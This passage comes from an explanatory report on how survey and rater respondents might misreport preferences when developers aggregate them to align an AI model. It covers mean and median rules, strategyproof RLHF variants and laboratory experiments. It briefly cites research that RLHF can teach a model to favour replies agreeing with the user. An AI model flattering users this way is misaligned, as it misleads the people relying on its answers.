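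Even for markets, some researchers consider the criterion too weak. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) objects that it limits each person's gain separately and then assumes that people settle for a nearly optimal report. The criterion doesn't guarantee that any positive fraction of participants will find honesty exactly optimal. Under the mean rule with evenly spread ideal points, for example, each person's possible gain shrinks to zero as n grows, but so does the share of people whose best report is their true ideal point. The paper proposes a stronger condition, that honesty is very likely to be the best strategy for all participants at once.

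Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016), in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, study how residents might divide a public budget between projects, using a rule that gives each group of residents influence in proportion to its size. In one of their examples, one of n voters values a library at 1/3 and a park at 2/3, while everyone else cares only about the library. If she is honest, the library gets the whole budget. If she claims to care only about the park, the park gets 1/n of the budget and she gains 1/(3n), which is negligible in a large city.

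In their other example, one voter values the library at 1/3 and the park at 2/3, a second voter has the opposite values, and everybody else is indifferent. The honest result is an even split. If the first voter claims to value only the park, the park gets everything and her utility rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even if there are a million other voters. The rule is still strategyproof in the large, because she would have to know that all but one of the other voters were indifferent. If she knows only the distribution of preferences, her expected gain vanishes. Similarly, if only 20 of 10,000 respondents to an AI survey have an opinion on an obscure question and the others skip it, each of the 20 has an influence of 1/20.

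A related difficulty arises when a decision-maker asks for information instead of preferences. In *Divide and Confer* (2026), Best, Quigley and colleagues study a decision-maker who must accept or reject a proposal, using reports from many people who each hold a small, separate piece of the evidence and are keener to accept than the decision-maker is. As the number of people grows, the influence of each report becomes negligible, but the conflict of interest remains. To make honesty worthwhile, the decision-maker has to commit to rejecting the proposal when the reports are suspiciously favourable, even though accepting it would be most valuable then. The risk of causing such a rejection discourages people from overstating their evidence, but the decision-maker sometimes loses a good proposal. Checking reports against one another would not help, because the pieces of evidence are independent.

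### Groups that exaggerate together

The 1/n gain applies to one person acting alone. A group that makes up a share α of respondents moves the mean by α times its average exaggeration, regardless of the survey's size. If 5% of respondents have an ideal point of 0.7 and all report 1, they raise the mean by 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. That takes 5 people in a survey of 100, or 50,000 in a survey of a million.

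When a group chooses its exaggeration jointly, α takes the place of 1/n in the formula for a single respondent. If the outcome would be m without exaggeration and each member has a cost of lying c, the best joint exaggeration is

x − t = α(t − m)/(α² + c).

For the group at 0.7, with m = 0.6 and c = 0.01, this is 0.4, which is more than the scale allows, so all its members report 1. A single respondent with the same ideal point in a survey of 10,000 would exaggerate by only 0.001. (The formula was worked for this text, as were the other calculations about groups.)

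Such a group can still gain by lying when lying itself lowers each member's utility, but the group is harder to hold together. When all 500 members report 1, each gains about 0.0028 from the better outcome and loses 0.0009 from lying, so they are better off than if they had all been honest. But in a survey of 10,000, a member who secretly tells the truth while the other 499 lie avoids the 0.0009 loss and gives up only about 0.000005 of the benefit. The group therefore needs something else, such as loyalty to a cause, to keep its members lying, unless one person controls all 500 accounts.

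Coordination matters less when people don't mind lying, because they already exaggerate as much as they can on their own. Renault and Trannoy cite a 1994 proof by Marc Bilodeau that once the reports under the mean rule form an equilibrium, no group can make all its members better off by changing its reports together. For example, those who want a higher outcome are already reporting 1. A developer who relies on people's dislike of lying therefore has the most reason to worry about groups. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) argues that a single voter may hardly affect a large election, and defines equilibrium as a situation that neither individuals nor groups have a reason to leave.

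Whether a larger sample dilutes a group depends on how the developer recruits people. If 500 activists join an open survey, they make up 5% of 10,000 respondents but 0.05% of a million. A random sample of the population includes a movement's members in proportion to its size, so their share stays the same as the sample grows.

A limit on the share of respondents who misreport also limits the possible error. If the developer could be sure that no more than 5% of respondents misreport, the true mean of the sample would be within 0.05 of the mean report, because no report can be more than 1 away from the truth. For every x, the true share of respondents at or below x would be within 5 percentage points of the reported share, so the median ideal point would lie between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the reports. None of these bounds depends on n. They are far tighter than the range of 0.36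 to 0.84, but they require the 5% limit, which the developer can't learn from the reports.

People can also err in the same direction without planning to. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that paid raters' working conditions could shift their judgements systematically, which would bias the reward model even if the raters judged independently. Shared conditions may also make their errors correlated, so that many answers contain less information than they seem to. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is only 0.01, then 10,000 answers contain as much information as about 99 independent ones, and more answers can never raise that number above 100.

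*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines the reward model that a developer would get from unlimited comparisons, with no sampling error. If people tend to favour replies that agree with the user, this reward model can do the same, and a larger sample would reproduce the tendency more exactly.

In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), the damage also depended on the share of altered answers. Reward models of several sizes lost half their signal only after between one-sixth and one-third of the labels had been corrupted, so a small amount of corruption did limited damage. But the usual measure of accuracy barely changed, so a developer relying on it might not notice the damage. The experiment dealt with corrupted labels in general, and a group pushing towards one particular result might need to corrupt fewer.

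### What respondents believe about their influence

A respondent decides how much to exaggerate based on how much influence she thinks she has. If she believes her answer has a weight of 1% in a survey of 10,000, when its true weight is 0.01%, she behaves as though there were 100 respondents. The person at 0.8 would report almost 1 instead of 0.802. If people's beliefs about their influence don't change with the size of the survey, their exaggeration doesn't change either, and the benefit of a larger sample disappears.

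The table, calculated for this report, shows the outcomes for the two example populations under different assumptions about costs and beliefs. Where lying has a cost, c = 0.01 for everyone.

| Assumption | Low-caution population | High-caution population |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| No cost of lying, any number of respondents | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cost of lying, 100 respondents | 0.49 | 0.74 |
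| Cost of lying, 10,000 respondents | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Cost of lying, 10,000 respondents who each believe they have 1% of the influence | 0.49 | 0.74 |

Respondents may plausibly overestimate their influence, since few have reason to work out the weight of one answer among 10,000. Laboratory experiments can measure the size of this error. A developer may also encourage it by telling people in the invitation that their voice will shape the assistant. This probably brings in more respondents, but it also gives them more reason to exaggerate.

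Telling people how little one answer counts can also discourage careful answers. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) points out that lack of influence makes honesty nearly optimal in large populations, but that economists have also used it to explain free-riding, where people leave others to contribute to something that benefits everyone. A carefully considered answer is such a contribution, so someone who knows that her answer will move the assistant by 0.00002 has little reason to lie but also little reason to think carefully about the question.

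Respondents can also be wrong about what the others will report. The equation m = 1 − F(m) assumes that everyone predicts the outcome correctly. Suppose respondents lose nothing by lying, and everyone in the high-caution population expects an outcome of 0.5. The people at 0.55 think they need to push the outcome up, so they report 1. Everybody else does too, and they get an assistant that refuses every request with any risk. The share of people who reported 1 is 1 − F(0.5), not 1 − F(m), so the developer would have to know what respondents had expected to learn anything about F from it.

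## Aggregation rules that remove the gain from misreporting

To interpret reports under the mean rule, a developer has to guess what respondents expected and how much they dislike lying. The developer can avoid this guesswork by choosing a rule under which nobody gains by misreporting. On a single scale, the median rule is the standard example.

### Why the median is strategyproof

The proof assumes *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each person likes an outcome less the further it is from her ideal point in either direction. She may dislike too much caution more than too little, or the reverse.

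If five respondents honestly report 0.1, 0.3, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.9, the median is 0.45. The respondent at 0.6 would like it to be higher. If she reports anything above 0.45, the median stays at 0.45. If she reports a number between 0.3 and 0.45, that number becomes the median, and if she reports less than 0.3, the median is 0.3. Her best possible outcome is therefore 0.45, which she gets by reporting honestly.

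The same reasoning works for each of the five respondents, whatever the others report. Let b and c be the two middle reports among the other four, with b no larger than c. The outcome is the respondent's own report if it lies between b and c, and otherwise whichever of the two is nearer to it. If her ideal point lies between b and c, she gets it by reporting it honestly. If it lies above c, an honest report yields c, and any other report would either leave the outcome at c or move it lower, further from her ideal. If it lies below b, an honest report yields b, and any other report would either leave the outcome at b or move it higher, again further from her ideal.

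The argument extends to any odd number of respondents. With an even number, the developer should decide in advance to use, say, the lower of the two middle reports. Averaging them would bring back the incentive to exaggerate, since with two respondents that average is the mean of all the reports.

Groups cannot gain by misreporting either. To raise the median above 0.45, at least one person whose ideal point is 0.45 or lower would have to report a higher number, and the higher median would leave her worse off.

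The ordinary median belongs to a larger family of rules. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) summarises a result that Hervé Moulin published in 1980. The result covers rules that use only people's ideal points, treat everyone alike and never choose an outcome that everybody would agree to change. Every strategyproof rule of this kind takes the median of the real reports and some fixed numbers, called *phantom reports*.

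If the phantoms are the fractions 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n, the median equals the outcome that Renault and Trannoy found for the mean rule when everybody exaggerates. A developer who finds that outcome acceptable could announce this median as the rule. Respondents would then have no reason to exaggerate, and the outcome would be the same.

### Honesty is safe but earns nothing extra

The median rule is less useful for measuring the whole preference distribution. The respondent at 0.6 gets an outcome of 0.45 whether she reports 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If the four respondents away from the median exaggerated fully, the five reports would be 0, 0, 0.45, 1 and 1. The developer would still find the correct median but would learn nothing about how far those four respondents' ideal points are from it.

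Other strategyproof rules have the same weakness. Jia shows that if people judge outcomes by their distance from an ideal point, then under any continuous strategyproof rule a respondent can move her report directly away from the outcome without changing it. (A continuous rule is one whose outcome never jumps when a report changes slightly.)

Exaggerating does carry a risk for someone who is unsure what the others will report. If c turned out to be 0.8, the respondent at 0.6 would get 0.8 by reporting 1, whereas an honest report would have given her 0.6 or something closer to it than 0.8. In a survey of 10,000, however, she may be practically certain that the median will be below 0.6. Then only her dislike of lying keeps her honest, and if she enjoys taking a strong stand, she can exaggerate with almost no risk of a worse result.

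The median rule also has equilibria with absurd outcomes. If all five people report 1, the outcome is 1, and none of them can change it alone. Strategyproofness does not rule this out, though it is hard to see why they would all report 1 when honesty is never worse for any of them.

### Majority votes on thresholds

A developer who wants to know all of F could replace the slider with votes between two settings. Suppose the developer randomly assigns 9,000 respondents to nine thresholds (0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9), with 1,000 people at each. Each group votes between the settings 0.05 below and 0.05 above its threshold, so the group at 0.3 chooses between 0.25 and 0.35. The developer then picks one group at random and adopts the setting that its majority chose.

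A respondent's vote matters only if the developer draws her group, and then it can only help the setting she votes for, so she should vote for the one she prefers. If she judges settings by their distance from her ideal point, she prefers 0.25 to 0.35 exactly when her ideal point is below 0.3. The share of the group that votes for 0.25 therefore estimates F(0.3), with a standard error of at most √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.016. The nine groups estimate F at nine points.

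Nobody can exaggerate a vote, and a false vote either changes nothing or produces the setting the voter likes less. The drawback is that the developer must be willing to adopt whichever decision is drawn by lot, including a choice between 0.05 and 0.15 that most of the population may dislike.

The incentive to misreport returns if respondents expect the developer to average the answers. The mean ideal point is roughly 0.05 plus 0.1 times the sum of the nine shares that vote for more caution. Each vote for more caution then raises the estimate by 0.0001, whatever the threshold. Someone at 0.6 who expects the estimate to be 0.5 should vote for more caution even if her threshold is 0.8.

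In the low-caution population, 60% of people have an ideal point of 0.65 and 40% have one of 0. If they voted honestly, 60% would favour more caution at every threshold up to 0.6 and nobody would above that. The estimated mean would be 0.41, close to the true 0.39. If they voted to move the average instead, 60% would vote for more caution at all nine thresholds, and the estimate would be 0.59. All nine votes would give the same result, so the developer would learn no more about F than from a slider under the mean rule.

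### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Strategyproofness is easy to achieve on a single scale or with two options, but not in general. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 studied rules that always pick one definite winner, when respondents may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win. They proved that such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a *dictatorship*, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins.

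The theorem no longer applies if a developer gives up one of its conditions. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof. Choosing the median of respondents' preferred options is also strategyproof if their preferences are single-peaked, but real preferences may not be. For example, a respondent might rank the guarded reply to the nurse last because it lectures her and still reveals the dose. That respondent prefers both ends of the caution scale to the middle, so the proof for the median does not apply.

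Another approach is to choose the winner partly at random. Gibbard later proved that any strategyproof rule of this kind must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that always choose from a fixed pair of options. The developer can also accept a small gain from misreporting, or introduce payments, which make respondents care about more than which option wins.

An and Du suggest replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that elect any option that beats every other by majority vote. Such rules can make manipulation rarer, but by the theorem they cannot eliminate it when all rankings are possible.

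### Medians on several scales

An assistant's behaviour varies on other scales besides caution. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median report on each scale separately. It is strategyproof if respondents judge outcomes by straight-line distance from their ideal. The squared distance is the sum of the squared gaps on each scale, so a respondent wants every gap to be as small as possible, and reporting honestly on each scale achieves this.

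Everyone may still prefer a different result. For example, three people might report their ideal levels of caution, warmth and detail. Each wants 1 on a different scale and 0 on the other two. The median is 0 on all three scales, which is a distance of 1 from each person's ideal. An outcome of 1/3 on every scale would be 0.82 from each ideal.

Jia studies how large such losses can be. The paper is about where to build a facility, such as a library, when residents report their own locations, but the mathematics is the same. Gravin and Jia had already shown that the total distance under the coordinate-wise median is never more than √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55, times the smallest possible total, however many people and scales there are. In September 2026, Jia showed that with at least three respondents, no other strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike and does not use chance has a better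 worst case.

Treating people unequally can help in a small group, but the advantage disappears as the population grows. For four people on three or more scales, counting one person's report twice reduces the worst-case ratio from at least 1.49 to 1.41. These results assume that everyone gives all the scales equal importance. They come from a single-author preprint that discloses using ChatGPT to develop and write some of the proofs, so independent checking would be valuable.

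### A strategyproof version of RLHF

Respondents in RLHF compare replies instead of reporting ideal points. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe each respondent by the weights she gives to d features of a reply, and look for the policy with the highest average utility. As in their paper, k is the number of respondents and n is the number of comparisons each one makes.

Even methods designed for diverse preferences can be manipulated. MaxMin-RLHF seeks the policy that maximizes the utility of whoever benefits least. Suppose one respondent gives accuracy a weight of 1 and ignores warmth, while another gives each a weight of 0.5. Reply A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and reply B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. A gives both people a utility of 0.5, whereas B gives the second only 0.375, so the method chooses A. If the first respondent answers as though she dislikes warmth as much as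 she likes accuracy, her utility from A appears to be 0. The method then chooses B, which raises her actual utility from 0.5 to 0.75.

A single respondent can also distort the policy through a feature that nobody cares about. In a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' example with numbers added, ten people care only about accuracy, and each gives it a weight of 0.1. An eleventh wants only for replies to mention her employer's product, and gives that a weight of 1, the maximum allowed. None of them cares whether a reply is a list.

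| | Accuracy | Product mentions | List format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

If everyone is honest and the method adds up utilities, A gets 10 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.99 and B gets 0.1. But if the eleventh respondent answers as though she cared only about lists, B gets 0.995 and wins. Her own utility rises from 0 to 0.1, while total true utility falls from 0.99 to 0.1. This works because she can claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. If the developer scaled everyone's weights to the same total size, as Ge and colleagues assume, the ten people who care about accuracy would outweigh her.

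Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of respondents. Suppose each of 100 respondents has a different favourite reply, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, and they all share a second choice that each values at 0.99. Choosing the shared reply gives a total utility of 99, while choosing anyone's favourite gives about 1. A strategyproof RLHF method would also give a strategyproof voting rule, and by Gibbard's results that rule must be a dictatorship, a choice from a fixed pair, or a lottery over these. A dictator, even one picked at random, would choose her own favourite, and a fixed pair may contain only replies that nobody likes.

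To get around this limit, the researchers assume that the developer can set the average amount of each feature independently of the others. A respondent then wants as much of a feature as possible if her weight on it is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. Each feature becomes a choice between two extremes, and with an odd number of respondents, the median weight is positive exactly when a majority wants more of that feature. In practice, features are often linked. For example, a more detailed reply is usually longer.

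Their method, the *pessimistic median of MLEs* (maximum likelihood estimates), has five steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each respondent's comparisons, choosing the weights that make her answers most probable.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a confidence set of the weights that are reasonably consistent with her answers.
3. Take the median weight on each feature, for every combination of weights that the confidence sets allow. This gives a set of possible medians.
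4. Score each policy by its utility under the least favourable weights in that set.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

For example, suppose caution ranges from −1 to 1 and three respondents have estimated weights on it of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. If each estimate could be off by 0.15, the median lies between −0.05 and 0.25. Because the median could be negative or positive, any amount of caution other than 0 might do harm, so the method sets caution to 0. If more answers reduce the possible error to 0.05, the median lies between 0.05 and 0.15, and the method sets caution to 1.

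If respondents could report their weights directly, honesty would be optimal. When the developer has to estimate the weights, an error can change the sign of a median, and this leaves a small possible gain from misreporting. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain is no more than a constant times

κ √((d + log(k/δ))/n).

The number κ is large if a respondent compared pairs of replies that hardly differed in some respect, because her answers then give little information about how much weight she puts on it. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each respondent would roughly halve this limit, but recruiting more respondents would not lower it.

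The method's average utility also falls short of the best possible. For honest respondents, the shortfall is at most a constant times

√(d log(k/δ)/k) + k κ* √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. More respondents reduce the first term but increase the second. Leaving the logarithms aside, ten times as many respondents would cut the first term to about a third and multiply the second by ten, unless each person also made 100 times as many comparisons. If 100 people made 50 comparisons each, then to keep the second term from growing, 1,000 people would have to make 5,000 each, or 5 million in all.

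The second term may exaggerate the problem. If every respondent's estimated weight is within 0.1 of their true weight, the median of the estimates is within 0.1 of the true median, however many respondents there are.

The first term has a more serious flaw. The proof treats the median of many people's weights as close to their average, which holds for symmetric distributions but not for skewed ones. If 60% of people have a weight of 0.1 on caution and 40% have a weight of −0.9, the median is 0.1 but the average is −0.3. The method would choose maximum caution when minimum caution gives the highest average utility, and surveying more people would not correct this.

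### Impact space and random dictatorship

Linked features no longer pose a difficulty if the assistant may choose between replies partly at random. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case, again with utilities that are weighted sums of features, but leaves aside how to estimate the weights.

They summarise an assistant by its *impact*. For each decision between two replies, they subtract the second reply's features from the first's and multiply the result by the probability that the assistant gives the first reply, minus one half. The impact is the average of these products over all the decisions the assistant will face. If the first reply is 1 point more cautious and half a point colder, and the assistant gives it 80% of the time, the decision contributes 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 to caution and 0.3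 × (−0.5) = −0.15 to warmth. A respondent with a weight of 0.6 on caution and 0.8 on warmth gains 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.06 from this decision, compared with choosing the reply by coin toss.

A respondent's welfare is the average of such gains, so the developer can settle each decision separately. Under *voting by issues*, respondents vote on each decision, and an extra vote for a reply never makes the assistant less likely to give it. A false vote can therefore only help the reply the voter likes less. Because the rule counts only votes, respondents can't change the result by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that all such rules are strategyproof.

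Under *random dictatorship*, the simplest case, the developer draws a respondent at random for each decision and follows her choice. If 60% of people prefer the frank reply to the guarded one, the assistant gives the frank reply 60% of the time. The developer does not need to build a separate model of each person, because one set of weights can reproduce the rule's average effect on every respondent, exactly or as closely as desired.

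Ordinary RLHF can work as a voting-by-issues rule if respondents always choose the reply they prefer, the assistant faces the same decisions as the respondents did, and it gives each reply with the probability the reward model predicts. This is compatible with the earlier Borda count example, where a group made B win by falsely ranking C above A, because only the highest-scoring reply mattered there. Here the same lie would make the assistant give C more often when the alternative is A, which the group does not want. Developers who train an assistant to favour high scores strongly are closer to the Borda case.

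If honest choices are partly random, RLHF gives respondents a reason to exaggerate even under these conditions. Someone who would honestly choose the frank reply 70% of the time does better by choosing it every time. In the first version of their paper, from August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues say misreporting is not a major issue for present chatbots but will probably matter more as algorithms make more consequential decisions.

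Random dictatorship can be very bad for average utility. If nine in ten people prefer reply A by 0.1 and one in ten prefers reply B by 2, then B is better on average, but the assistant would still give A 90% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. However, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare in data on kidney allocation, food donations, Moral Machine dilemmas and chatbot replies. They inferred strength of preference from how consistently each person chose, so their calculations treat a careful respondent as someone who cares a lot.

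### A limit on what groups can gain

With more than two replies to choose from, random dictatorship requires the developer to know how many people have each reply as their favourite. The results of pairwise comparisons don't always show this. Suppose half of one population ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while a second population is split between B, A, C and C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but the favourites are A and C in the first and B and C in the second.

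In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose an approximation called population-proportional alignment. For each reply, they find the lowest share of votes it gets against any rival. People who like that reply best choose it over every rival, so their share of the population cannot be higher than this figure. The assistant then gives each reply with a probability proportional to its figure. For the nurse's question, the figures are 0.6 for the frank reply, 0.4 for the guarded one and 0 for the refusal, so the assistant is frank 60% of the time and guarded 40% of the time.

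The method is not strategyproof, but it limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. If a share w of the population has the same favourite, the group cannot raise its probability above (w + 1)/2 by misreporting. This guarantee is weak, since it would allow a group of 10% to get its favourite 55% of the time. Kim and colleagues also give a tighter limit, u/(u + 1 − w), where u is the favourite's lowest share against any rival. For the nurse's question, this limit equals each group's share of the population, so neither group can gain.

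A proportional rule gives every group's favourite reply some chance of being chosen, so it cannot always choose the reply that beats all others by majority vote. With M replies, no method that relies on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share.

The researchers tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Under standard RLHF, a single group's misreporting raised the probability of its favourite film by 0.061 on average, compared with less than 0.001 under one version of their method. People preferred the film recommended by the most proportional version to a random one only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF.

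### What the rules give up

The low-caution population, with 60% of people at 0.65 and 40% at 0, shows how the rules for a single scale compare.

| Rule | Outcome | Average distance from ideal points | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, everyone honest | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Mean, everyone exaggerates | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Median with phantom reports | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Median | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
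| Random dictatorship | 0.65 or 0 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The median is the best of these rules if being twice as far from one's ideal point is twice as bad. If being twice as far is four times as bad, the mean of honest reports is best, and the median's average loss is about 70% higher. Trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme reports before averaging, are a compromise between the median and the mean.

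The median gives the 40% whose ideal point is 0 no influence, since the outcome would be the same if their ideal point were 0.6. When there are several scales, a 49% minority can lose on all of them. Random dictatorship gives the 40% what they want 40% of the time, but it also gives much smaller groups what they want in proportion to their size. If 2% of people want the assistant to help with dangerous requests, it will do so 2% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to limit the harm to any respondent, but their method requires information about how strongly people feel, and they do not show that the resulting rule is strategyproof.

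None of the strategyproof rules in the table considers how strongly people feel. Someone who would hardly notice a change from 0.65 to 0.6 has as much influence as someone who cares a great deal about it. A rule that gave stronger feelings more weight would give people a reason to exaggerate theirs, unless they had to give up more to make a stronger claim.

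## Laboratory tests of the mean and median rules

The theory predicts that if people care only about the outcome, almost everyone should report one end of the scale under the mean rule, and nobody can gain by misreporting under the median rule. An ordinary survey can't properly test the prediction about the mean rule, because a report of 1 may come from someone who is exaggerating or from someone who really wants as much caution as possible. Economists avoid this problem in the laboratory by assigning people their preferences.

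### Paying people to want something

In a method economists call *induced preferences*, the experimenter gives each subject an ideal point and pays her more the closer the group's outcome comes to it. A subject with an ideal point of 6 might earn 20 points minus the distance between the outcome and 6. She has a financial reason to want an outcome of 6, whatever she thinks of the number, and the experimenter can see exactly how far her report differs from 6.

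*Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011) used induced preferences to study votes on the quantity of a public good, because theoretical models disagreed about how much people would misreport. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) says that Marchese and Montefiori's results fit the prediction that people would give extreme reports.

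De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, tested larger groups, with 21 students in each, at the University of Milano-Bicocca. The students received ideal points and chose numbers from 0 to 20. The mean rule applied to 168 students and the median rule to another 84. Each student made 25 choices in five phases and earned 15 cents per point for one randomly chosen round from each phase. The average payment was about €13. The instructions told students to choose a number and explained how the result would determine their pay, without mentioning voting or parties.

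### How far people exaggerate under the mean rule

In half of the mean-rule sessions in Milan, each number from 0 to 20 was the ideal point of exactly one student, and everyone knew this. In equilibrium, students below 10 report 0, students above 10 report 20, and the student at 10 reports 10. The researchers left out students at 0, 10 and 20, whose equilibrium report is also their honest one. Of the remaining reports, 44% matched the equilibrium prediction exactly and 9% were honest. The figures were almost the same in the sessions where students didn't know how the ideal points were spread. Counting reports that missed by only 1 point raises the shares to 49% and 14%. Exaggeration was much more common than honesty, but more than a third of reports matched neither the prediction nor the student's ideal point, even within 1 point.

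Students near the middle of the scale were the least likely to exaggerate all the way to the end of it. Only 23% of reports from students whose ideal was 8, 9, 11 or 12 did so, compared with 58% from students within three points of an end. The payments don't explain this, because students near the middle had more to gain from exaggerating fully. If the other 20 students average 10, a student at 9 who reports 0 instead of 9 brings the outcome 9/21 = 0.43 points closer to her ideal, while a student at 2 who reports 0 instead of 2 brings it 2/21 = 0.10 points closer.

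Different expectations don't explain it either. In the first phase, De Sinopoli and colleagues asked students what average they expected from the others, and the answers did not seem to depend on the student's own position. Many who expected an average of 10 still chose a number in the middle, or even at the wrong end. The researchers suggest that people are drawn to the outcome they expect. Perhaps 0 also seems a more natural answer to a student at 2 than to a student at 9.

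In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, 120 subjects, mainly students in Karlsruhe, divided 100 units of money among three projects in groups of five. Each subject played three sets of ideal points, with five rounds in which she knew only her own and three in which she knew everyone's. She could earn up to €2 a round, and earned less the more money would have to move between projects to reach her ideal division. Under the mean rule, 36% of proposals matched the equilibrium exactly, 49% came close to it, and about 6% were honest. An earlier Karlsruhe experiment, in a 2014 doctoral thesis by Block, compared the mean and median rules with only two projects, so each division was a point on a single scale. Subjects in that experiment also reported strategically under the mean rule.

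Subjects hardly needed to calculate anything in the experiment in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019). Groups of five students at the University of Cyprus chose a number from 1 to 100. For at least 20 seconds, each student's screen showed all five ideal points, the others' current reports and the payoffs that would result, and she could change her own report at any time. Of the 135 students, 45 used the mean rule. They played 80 rounds and earned €15.10 on average.

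Most of the participants' reports were at one end of the scale, but the outcomes still fell short of the equilibrium prediction. The best fit to the data put 77% of the weight on the equilibrium outcome and 23% on the outcome that honest reports would have produced.

| Experiment | Group size | Rounds | Reports under the mean rule | Reports under the median rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Sinopoli and colleagues | 21 | 25 | 44% at the predicted end, 9% honest | 20% honest |
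| Puppe and Rollmann | 5 | 24 | 36% exactly as predicted, 6% honest | 19% honest |
| Louis and colleagues | 5 | 80 | Most at an end, on average 20 points out of 100 from the ideal point | On average 13 points out of 100 from the ideal point |

### Dropping the most extreme reports

A *trimmed mean* discards an equal number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. Figure skating has used the *Olympic mean*, which drops the highest and lowest scores, so that no single judge can decide the result with an extreme mark. One might naturally expect trimming to discourage exaggeration as well.

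Louis and colleagues prove that it does not. Unless the rule discards everything except the median, nearly everyone still reports an end of the scale in equilibrium. (They consider only equilibria in which no group could gain by changing its reports together. This excludes absurd equilibria like the one in which everyone reports 1.)

For example, suppose five people have ideal points of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85. Under the Olympic mean they report 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The rule drops one 0 and one 1, and the remaining reports average 0.33. If the person at 0.65 reported honestly, the rule would drop a 0 and the only 1, and the remaining reports would average 0.22. That is further from her ideal point, so she prefers to report 1. The rule removes only one exaggerated report at each end, so the others still affect the average.

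In the laboratory, dropping the highest and lowest reports hardly changed how much people misreported. The table gives average distances on the scale from 1 to 100.

| | Mean | Olympic mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from the respondent's own ideal point | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| Outcome from the group's mean ideal point | 8.5 | 8.2 | 11.2 |
| Outcome from the group's median ideal point | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.3 |

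The difference between 20.3 and 19.5 is not statistically significant, nor is the difference between 8.5 and 8.2. A developer who wanted the mean ideal point would have gained nothing from trimming, and would have done worse with the median. A developer who wanted the median ideal point should have used the median rule. The researchers deliberately chose ideal points for which the rules should give different outcomes, so the sizes of these gaps are not typical of all groups.

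### Honesty under the median rule

The median rule made people more honest. In Milan, 20% of reports under this rule equalled the student's ideal point, about twice the share under the mean rule. The other 80% of reports under the median rule were false, even though honesty was always a best strategy.

Many of the false reports were harmless to the students who made them because they lay on the same side of the median as the student's ideal point. In the Milan phases where students learned each outcome and kept the same ideal point, about half or more of the reports were of this type, with students choosing some number on the same side of the last median as their ideal point.

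In their budget experiment, Puppe and Rollmann could not apply the plain median, because the median amounts for the three projects need not add up to 100. They therefore scaled the three medians up or down to reach that total. With this scaling, participants can again gain by misreporting. Suppose the medians are 10, 10 and 60, so the rule multiplies each by 1.25 and the projects get 12.5, 12.5 and 75. In one of the experiment's sets of ideal points, a participant who wanted exactly 20, 20 and 60 could get it by proposing 35, 35 and 30, which is less than she wanted for the third project. Her proposal lowers the third median to 30, and scaling up 10, 10 and 30 gives 20, 20 and 60.

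None of the students in this position found the trick. Honesty was the natural equilibrium strategy in 18 of the 20 roles, but only 19% of all proposals were honest. About 60% were best replies to honest proposals from the rest of the group, so roughly two proposals in five were false but would have done the students who made them no harm if the others had been honest. When students knew everyone's ideal points, those whose ideal division determined the outcome were honest 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the others. Some students said in a questionnaire that they had misreported to irritate the others.

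Under the median rule, the outcome depends most on the honesty of the person at the median. In Cyprus, that person reported a number less than 3 points from her ideal on average. The people furthest from the median reported numbers 19 points from their ideals, about as far off as under the mean rule. The median rule therefore produced the right outcome there but a poor record of what most people wanted. It did less well in Milan, where the outcome varied from round to round and did not settle at the true median of 10. In theory, respondents under the median rule need no information about each other, but in these experiments the rule worked best where people had full information. The studies also differed in group size and number of rounds.

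Puppe and Rollmann nevertheless found that students did clearly better under the scaled median, earning about 39 cents a round compared with 33 under the mean rule. The main equilibrium gives the same division under both rules, so perfectly strategic students would have earned the same amount. The gap arose because students made mistakes, which reduced earnings more under the mean rule, where every proposal affects the division.

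### Experience, feedback and difficulty

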